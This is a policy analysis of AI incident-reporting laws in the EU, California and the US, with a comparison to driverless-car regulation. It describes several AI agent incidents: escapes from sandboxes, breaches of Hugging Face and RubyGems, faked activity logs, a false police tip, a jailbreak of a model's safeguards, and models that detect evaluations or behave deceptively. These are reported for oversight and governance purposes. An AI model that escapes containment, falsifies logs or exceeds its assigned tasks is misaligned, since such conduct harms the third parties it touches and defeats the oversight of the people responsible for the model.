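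The Act defines a serious incident by its result, and most of the definition's four parts are easy to rule out here. Nobody died or suffered serious harm to their health. Critical infrastructure means assets needed for essential services such as energy, so Hugging Face probably does not qualify, and the disruption would also have to be irreversible. The third part covers breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A large theft of personal data might qualify, but five datasets about AI tests would be a weak case.

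That leaves serious harm to property or the environment. "Harm to property" suggests a burnt warehouse or a crashed car. Hugging Face still had its servers and the data that the agents copied. Its main losses were probably staff time for investigating and replacing credentials, and perhaps some of its customers' trust. A lawyer could argue that a compromised server is damaged property, but would then have to show that the damage was serious.

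The Commission has taken a broader view. In August 2025 it endorsed a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, drafted by independent experts, and OpenAI signed it. The Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, among the events that companies should report, and gives them five days from learning that their model was involved. If OpenAI learned this on 20 July, it had until 25 July to report. But a voluntary code cannot widen a definition in the Act, so a developer that had not signed could still argue that a breach like this one falls outside that definition.

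The Act may also not cover the research model that was mainly responsible for the incident. It regulates models that companies place on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. OpenAI never meant to release this one. The strongest basis for requiring a report is therefore the role of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data into a public dataset. Had the research model acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report to the AI Office, even for a worse attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

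OpenAI notified the EU authorities. However, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that EU rules require neither an independent investigation after a notification nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

### Why California said no

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require harm that the hack did not cause, so only the fourth, which covers models that deceive their developer, could have applied.

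In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyzed that category in detail in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). When they wrote, nothing public showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The faked activity logs are considerably stronger evidence, but they came to light two weeks after Snow spoke.

The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, but only of assigned targets inside a sandbox, so Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this condition.

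The hardest condition is that the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider a breach with little financial harm and no injuries to be far from the disasters that SB 53 targets. But OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot" and said that agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether this shows a *material* increase in risk, and a company's lawyers would naturally choose the reading that requires no report.

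Arnold and Llerena's more general complaint is that the test is circular. A developer often cannot tell whether an event involved deception, or raised the risk of catastrophe, until someone has investigated it, but the law requires the report that might prompt an investigation only after those facts are known. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws have the same problem.

A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair description of the law, and whether this breach was reportable made little practical difference. If the duty had applied from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to send the state a confidential report containing little more than a date and a short summary, and it had already disclosed more than that publicly on 21 July.

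SB 53's narrowness mattered more for the warnings OpenAI saw in late May, which were nowhere near reportable under the law. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have applied to the incident. That bill covered near misses and had a 72-hour deadline. If the May warnings had met its test of increased risk, the state could have had a report by early June, five weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

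### Incidents that stayed hidden for longer

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach quickly once it knew about it. Other incidents took far longer to become public, and they are a better guide to the gaps in reporting laws.

RubyGems is a public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language. In May somebody flooded it with malicious packages, including more than 2,000 on 11 and 12 May, and its maintainers stopped accepting new accounts for four days. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* reports that the packages were used to make another service's computers download British local government documents, even though anyone could have read them online. The attackers also tried to steal users' access keys, apparently without success.

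On 11 September the nonprofit Nightingale Collective concluded that the attackers were OpenAI's agents. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field, and the files they fetched matched those in another OpenAI incident. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that people in the RubyGems community told the group OpenAI had never informed them. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used the platform and described their tasks as "benign".

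Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, suggested that OpenAI had either failed to find the attack in its own records or found it and kept quiet. A stricter reporting duty would help in the second case but do little in the first. Under both SB 53 and the EU's Code, the reporting period starts when the company learns what happened, so a company that does not look has no deadline to meet. Raising the penalty for late reports could even make such a company slightly less willing to search its old logs.

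Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. On 9 October it disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of these incidents minimal. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

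| Incident | When it happened | When the victim learned whose agents were responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 21 July, from OpenAI |
| RubyGems | May | September, from outside researchers |
| False police tip | July | About two months later, from Anthropic |

The false tip does not fit any of California's categories and would be hard to fit into the EU's definition. Yet only the police could judge whether it had misled a murder investigation, and for two months they did not know to check. Broadening SB 53 would not necessarily have helped the police, because its reports are confidential and its reporting duty does not require a developer to tell the victim.

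The number of other such incidents is disputed. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had admitted more than 80 to investigators. Not all of these were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and that every major laboratory faces it.

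If the complaint is right, an investigation uncovered about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had published. The suit seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each of two OpenAI entities and a court order requiring OpenAI to remedy the danger. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though a court order could cost it much more.

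### Proposed repairs and what they would cost

OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but the company now wants California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. GovAI's brief and the LawAI article recommend many of the same changes.

Both proposals would make companies report some near misses, or dangerous events in which no one has been hurt. Arnold and Llerena would require a report when an event is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risk. That could include unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures. Their rule would have covered the agents' internet access in May.

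Agents try forbidden things constantly during training, so a rule that covered every attempt would produce more reports than a small state office could handle. The office could manage reports of eighty losses of control at one company, but not of thousands of attempts to open a hidden file. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency adjust the list of reportable events by regulation and drop types of event once they are well understood. They would also allow a short notice first and a full report later, so that engineers would not have to stop work on a live incident to write the report.

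Developers are usually the first to use their most capable models, sometimes with the safeguards reduced, as in this test. GovAI would therefore extend reporting to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would close the gap in the EU's coverage of unreleased models, but officials would receive sensitive information about companies' research and have to protect it.

A badly designed duty could also discourage safety work. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, it can avoid reporting by doing fewer or weaker assessments. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for the assessments and require periodic reports. They also object to state laws that restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal use, since the federal government is better placed to deal with national security threats.

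GovAI would require an independent investigation after a sufficiently serious incident or near miss. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says such an investigation needs, among other things, the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts and interviews with staff, and acknowledges that a full one could take weeks or months. It would also mean giving outsiders access to an unreleased model that had just shown it could break into other companies.

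Who appoints the investigators matters as much as how much time they get. In August OpenAI chose them and agreed on the scope of their work. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Having the state assign auditors would reduce that pressure, but the state would need staff who could tell good auditors from bad ones.

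GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must keep and to require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer. The RubyGems attack shows why both matter, because researchers had to identify the attackers partly from three letters in a package name. Storing records for many thousands of agents costs money, and the records may contain personal data or working attack methods that could be stolen. Because some agents in this case faked their logs, a developer would also have to keep the originals where agents cannot alter them.

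GovAI would pilot **safe harbour** arrangements that reward early and candid reports. Companies might want this protection after seeing what happened to OpenAI. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents, and that number is now evidence against it, as lawyers at other laboratories will have noticed. But a broad immunity would also protect a company that had ignored warnings for six weeks, and if it extended to private lawsuits, it would take away a victim's best chance of compensation.

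Part of the answer may be to have one office learn from reports and another impose penalties. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses this choice. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential reports from pilots and others, while the Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that someone reports to NASA within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. A similar waiver for AI could cover near misses and leave companies liable for actual harm.

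### What followed from California's executive order

On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which asked state agencies and a group of outside experts to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that some of the order's ideas, such as a required "kill switch", had been in the bill he vetoed two years earlier. The order also asked the group to consider redefining critical safety incidents to include losses of control like the Hugging Face breach.

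Its immediate effect was to speed up the two auditing laws Newsom had just signed, and it did not by itself change any company's reporting duties. The state must now publish criteria for independent verifiers by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on a register of AI auditors by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. They would expand the list of reportable incidents and cut the deadline for critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours. For the Hugging Face breach, the wider list would matter more than the shorter deadline, since OpenAI went public within about a day of making the connection. For the sightings in May, a 48-hour deadline could have made a difference, but only if the new definition covered them and the team that saw them understood they were reportable.

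Much of the rest is preventive. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists mandatory baseline standards, independent testing from training through deployment, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The state could also order an emergency shutdown, but only if officials had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could challenge it in court. The emergency office would then have to investigate and update its safety guidance so that other companies could learn from the shutdown.

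None of this is law yet. Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Why no report could have stopped the breach

The agents' activity inside Hugging Face ended by 13 July, but OpenAI did not learn of it until 20 July. No reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could have protected Hugging Face.

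An earlier report about the events in May might have helped, but only if someone at the emergency office had seen that agents leaving notes on a package server were a serious danger, and had then persuaded OpenAI to suspend its tests. The office had no power to order a suspension. Even SB 1047's bar on dangerous models would not have applied, since it exempted evaluations, though the bill's security and shutdown requirements might have done more.

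Better containment at OpenAI and monitoring that halted a test when agents escaped could have stopped the breach. OpenAI has since tightened its sandboxes, restricted internet access and put more computing power into monitoring. California's complaint alleges that these changes were still not enough on 20 September, when another agent escaped during training and reached an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems detected the escape within minutes but did not stop the run automatically. The run allegedly continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in, so even a one-hour reporting deadline would have passed while the agent was still running.

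## Stopping a model before release: the United States in 2026

By the time OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face in July 2026, Congress had passed no law on when officials may block an AI model. The federal government had nevertheless used an export statute to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and had asked OpenAI to delay a full release, which it did.

### A voluntary review before release

In April, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company gave access only to selected partners. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409. It told agencies to design a framework under which developers could show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, so that officials could look for national security risks.

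Developers could decline. The order ruled out any mandatory licence or permit. According to the legal site Just Security, Trump could not lawfully have created one through the order, because it invoked no statute.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether companies that join can still share their models with foreign governments. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and relies on cooperation that Chinese developers were never likely to offer.

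Officials have not said how they decide whether a model is advanced enough to review. Tech Policy Press argues that a computing-power threshold can only pick out models for closer inspection, because later fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous without pushing it past the threshold.

### The export-control order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. Someone close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test it and approved the release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to supply either model to any foreign country or foreign national without a licence, including foreigners on its own staff. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent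 it sets* reports that the company had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. Other experts doubted that the law applied. Customers use these models by sending requests to a company's computers, and export rules generally do not cover remote access.

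In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would obtain the models. The government published no evidence of a specific threat. The order apparently followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it was meant to refuse. Anthropic replied that the method had uncovered only minor flaws, which other public models could also find, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic in an open letter. Security executive Katie Moussouris said such information was far more valuable to defenders than to attackers, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*.

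The administration blamed Anthropic's reaction to the problem. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quotes a senior official saying so, and a White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The flaw could have been minor even if the company was slow to deal with it, and outsiders can't tell without the evidence.

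Anthropic had little chance of a quick appeal. The 2018 Act exempts decisions under it from the usual judicial review statute for agencies, so the company would have had to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or breached the Constitution. Anthropic negotiated instead. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with officials on future releases, and tell them about any malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Anthropic had in effect accepted a reporting duty to get a preventive limit lifted. But the terms were settled in private and don't bind any other developer.

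### GPT-5.6 and the charge of "de facto" licensing

On 26 June, with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI said that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government had requested this limited release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

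In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues more fully that none of these steps was a licensing system by itself, but together they worked like one because OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor. The claim about OpenAI's motives is an inference, but a reasonable one. Lutnick's language supports it, as he announced that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

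Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. But an administration with unpublished criteria could hold back one company's model while letting a favoured rival release its own, or give one political party early access before an election. A licensing statute would normally give applicants a standard to meet, a decision with reasons and access to a court. OpenAI and Anthropic were delayed without those protections. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing.

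The speed of the June order had some merit. If the flaw had been as serious as officials feared, a hearing that took months would have been useless. But a law could let officials suspend a model at once and then require them to justify the suspension in court within days.

Control over release also does not cover a company's internal tests. OpenAI's agents, a few of them running on GPT-5.6 Sol, began attacking Hugging Face the day after Axios reported the all-clear. They came from such a test, which no decision about the public launch would have stopped.

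### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI imposed a stricter limit on itself in September. Reuters reported on the 28th that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

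Unlike the June order, this decision was based on test results, came with a general explanation of what was wrong, and was made before any customer depended on the model. But OpenAI wrote the standard, judged whether the model met it, and could have lowered it, which SB 53 allows.

| Decision | Who decided | Legal basis | Published evidence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release, from June | Developers choose whether to join | Executive order, no statute | Framework kept secret | None known |
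| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Commerce secretary | 2018 export control act | No specific threat disclosed | Narrow court challenge, but Anthropic negotiated |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request | None cited | No public standard | None, though OpenAI could have refused |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | Company standards | Short account of failed tests | None |

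Tests of this kind are also becoming harder to trust. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, reports more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass and still be dangerous.

A company that limits itself risks falling behind its competitors. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company that expects its rivals to carry on has less reason to wait, which is a large part of the case for a law that binds them all.

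### Two legal tests for blocking a model

Anthropic said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). It has since proposed two rather different versions of that process, first in a draft bill that it circulated in Congress and that Politico published on 16 October, and then in an outline that Amodei published on 30 November.

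Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the October draft would let Commerce suspend a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and exceeded the thresholds in SB 53 ($1 billion in damage, or 50 people killed or seriously injured). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Even then, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other federal agency could suspend a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

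Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The judge would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

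Amodei (2026) proposes much broader powers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, lists these powers in detail. Developers would have to assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. Evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do. An agency would set safety requirements for models above certain capability levels and could block the training or use of any model that did not meet them.

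| | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Amodei's plan, November |
|---|---|---|
| When the government may block | Imminent catastrophic risk | Unacceptable risk, or high capability without required safeguards |
| Who decides | A federal judge | An agency, through a defined process |
| Who evaluates | Evaluators who certify themselves | Government staff or licensed outsiders |
| Stronger state laws | Overrides many frontier AI laws | Mostly allowed |

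The word "imminent" makes a large difference. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $100 billion of damage within the next two years. The expected loss is $2 billion, twice the bill's threshold, but a judge could easily find that no particular disaster was imminent and refuse the order. Under Amodei's plan, the agency could demand better safeguards because of what the model can do, without predicting when the model would cause harm. California's vetoed SB 1047, whose test was whether a risk was unreasonable, would also have avoided the problem of timing.

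The two tests would probably have led to different results in 2026. On the public evidence, Commerce would have struggled to show a judge that Fable 5 was about to cause a billion-dollar disaster. The October draft has provisions on containment failures, which Hashim praises, but the agents OpenAI saw escaping in May would hardly have met the draft's test for blocking a model. Under Amodei's plan, an agency could have barred OpenAI from continuing to run them until the company had a secure sandbox, but the agency would first have had to write that requirement and learn that OpenAI was not meeting it.

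Anthropic has a fair answer to the charge that its bill was too weak. It had just lost its two best models for nearly three weeks on evidence the public never saw, so it wanted any further order to go through a judge first. Its spokesperson said the bill would let the government block dangerous deployments, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Bullock still thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill in Congress, partly because its evaluators would need no licence and would compete to offer the easiest audit at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators and let the government revoke their licences. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach, wants the act to go further and let officials push companies to fix weaknesses before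 a catastrophe is imminent.

After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on state laws. Amodei's November plan addresses many of the other complaints, but it is only an outline. He calls for a "defined administrative process" but does not describe it, so it is not yet clear how a company could challenge an order like the one Anthropic received in June.

Amodei also wants the law to require a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company can use a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. This would keep people involved when AI systems are improving their successors, and leave time to find problems before the next model inherits them. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself.

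Some critics think even this plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a halt as "infeasible and undesirable", arguing that it would let authoritarian states get ahead and that companies can build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports the plan's principles but doubts that risk reports and audits would constrain a company determined to satisfy only the letter of the law.

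### Prevention by design or resilience

These proposals all assume that the model is the right place to intervene. *When Code Isn't Law* (Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, 2024) argues for this view. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants can compare a design with a specification, but a deep-learning model's behaviour emerges from training rather than from a design, and an inspector cannot determine it by examining the finished model. The paper therefore proposes that an expert agency license and contain today's models while researchers work on systems whose safety they can prove mathematically.

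That approach puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, which has to hold a model back if nobody can show that it is safe enough. But it is hard to specify what must be proved. Engineers can define a memory error precisely, and they could provably limit which commands an agent sends to a breaker it controls. Manipulating someone and helping a criminal are much harder to define formally.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) favours concentrating on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. It points out that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from phishing, while an email provider that sees thousands of suspicious messages is better placed to stop the fraud. The paper also argues that restricting powerful models to a few companies creates single points of failure, and that such restrictions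 become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. Reporting duties fit this approach well because people need to hear about failures before they can strengthen their defences against them.

The dispute over Fable 5 gives their argument some support. If Moussouris was right, the shutdown took a useful tool away from the people who repair software. But resilience works best when defenders have time to prepare and people can recover, as when a bank refunds a stolen deposit. A laboratory cannot recall a virus that is already spreading, although other controls, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, might stop someone from making it. Supporters of prevention reply that these defences are incomplete and that a developer should wait until they are ready. Shavell's criteria also favour a limit in advance in such cases, because no company could pay for the harm.

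Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, take a middle position. They want the government to build up its expertise and strengthen society's defences now, and to work out in advance which developments in automated AI research would justify slowing companies down. They are not sure the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks, and they want to avoid creating a regulator that someone could misuse.

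### Objections to licensing

Guha, Lawrence, Gailmard and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), doubt that governments are ready to license AI. A licensing agency needs a clear idea of what it is licensing, reliable tests and staff who can apply them. It also has to choose between conflicting goals, such as openness and security, and its requirements may protect established companies from new ones. If Reuters' source is right, officials approved Fable 5 and then changed their minds within three days, which suggests that a review before release may not settle whether a model should be released.

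Judge and colleagues could reply that poor tests are a reason to be more cautious about releasing models. That argument is persuasive for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, but less so for one whose worst likely failure is a bad translation. The FRONTIER Act addresses the shortage of official expertise more practically, by letting competing private verifiers improve their methods, though it would still need officials who can recognise a bad verifier.

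Licensing could also restrict speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether model weights count as speech but would still build constitutional protections into any licensing system. When the government restrains publication, these protections usually include clear standards, quick decisions and prompt access to a court. The Cato Institute worries that even voluntary standards could push developers to narrow the lawful speech their models produce. The James Madison Institute warned that a regulatory choke point would eventually become a political tool, whoever designed it. It preferred voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which leaves the final decision to the company.

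David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, accuses Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. In August he compared federal testing to a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for their licences, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He added that federal regulators take years to approve new drugs and aircraft.

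Amodei replies that the rules he has supported apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Hot Air counters that the October draft defined frontier models as those trained with at least 10^25 operations. Today's leading models use about 10^27, so the draft would have covered models trained with a hundredth as much computing power. This is a good objection, but Congress could easily address it by adopting California's higher threshold and its lighter duties for smaller companies.

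Hot Air also alleges that many of the likely auditors have financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Self-certified evaluators paid by the laboratories would be more open to that suspicion than government examiners, whom Amodei's plan allows.

GPT-5.6 waited 12 days for its broad launch and Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, far shorter than the years-long queue Sacks predicts. But officials were dealing with only a few models. A law could set a deadline after which a company may go ahead, although some models would then be approved only because an understaffed agency ran out of time.

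Sacks also fears that China would overtake the United States while American companies waited. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) also said the June restrictions could help Chinese competitors. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to slow China down and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. The size of that advantage is disputed. Hot Air cites one index on which the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in November. Amodei's waiting period would let a company sell its new model in the meantime, but it would slow work on the next one. An American limit also would not restrict a Chinese model that anyone can already download, so against that model Americans would have to rely on the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

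## Driverless cars in California: permits before driving, crash reports after

Driverless taxis are among the few AI systems that need a permit before they operate and whose operators must report harm afterwards. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which companies may run cars without a driver, and where. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects reports of their crashes. Both requirements have applied since 2021. In that time, one company has misled its regulators and another has lost access to the state's freeways.

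### Permission in stages

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* prohibits running a car in autonomous mode on public roads except as state law and the DMV's regulations allow. A company first tests with a safety driver in the car, then without one, and only then applies to carry the public. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* reports that ordinary cars must cover 50,000 miles in each testing phase, and that at least 26 other states have less prescriptive rules.

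California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* governs the last application, which must describe a *safety case*, an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough. The company must also define the car's *operational design domain*, the roads and conditions it can handle, and certify that the car cannot drive itself outside them. The DMV approves the application if it is satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. An official therefore makes the first judgment about safety before the cars carry passengers, whereas SB 1047 would have left that judgment to the developer.

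To charge fares, a company needs a second permit, from the California Public Utilities Commission. In August 2023 the commission let Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour.

A permit covers particular areas, types of road, speeds and hours. To add freeways or raise its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, a company must apply again after at least 25,000 miles of testing. It must also show that it can pay for damage its cars cause, up to $5 million under state law. For an ordinary crash, this requirement largely deals with Shavell's problem of the judgment-proof firm. Each car carries a recorder that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the data for three years.

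After granting a permit, the DMV can still cut the size of a company's fleet, bar it from certain roads or require a human in the car, and it can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. It can also suspend the permit immediately if the company has misrepresented safety information. The company may ask for a hearing, but an immediate order stays in force while it waits.

### The federal duty to report crashes

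A company can use a driverless system without federal approval as long as the vehicle meets the ordinary standards for things like brakes and lights. According to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, announced only in July 2026 that it would fund work towards the first performance standards for automated driving. Until those exist, it mostly looks for defects in cars already on the road and has companies recall them.

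NHTSA's main source of information is a reporting duty that it created in 2021 and last amended in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). The order covers crashes in which the automated system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the end of the crash. A crash means a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. This includes an impact between two other road users if the driverless car helped to cause it, for example by braking suddenly.

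| Crash involving an automated driving system | Deadline before June 2025 | Deadline now |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 1 day | 5 days |
| An air bag deploys or a vehicle needs towing | 5 days | 5 days |
| Other property damage above $1,000 | Monthly | Monthly |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly | Monthly |
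| Damage of $1,000 or less, if another vehicle hit the car | Monthly | None |

Companies had complained that the one-day deadline forced them to keep staff on call at weekends and led to inaccurate reports. NHTSA accepts much of this in its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026). Its own follow-up often began several days after a report arrived, and most companies contacted it directly about particularly noteworthy crashes anyway. The 2025 amendment also removed duplicate reports, routine updates with no new information and monthly reports from companies with no crashes. NHTSA estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319. This is a small burden, roughly the work of ten full-time employees across the industry.

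The reporting period starts when a company has notice of a crash, and the order defines notice broadly. A news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit is enough, even if the company has not verified the allegation. A company that reports late or untruthfully can face civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA publishes most of what it receives, although companies can ask it to withhold the written account of the crash.

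The order does not cover congestion caused by empty cars, or cases where a driverless car blocks an ambulance without touching it. According to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), NHTSA warned developers in July 2026 of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. Crash reports alone would not have revealed that pattern.

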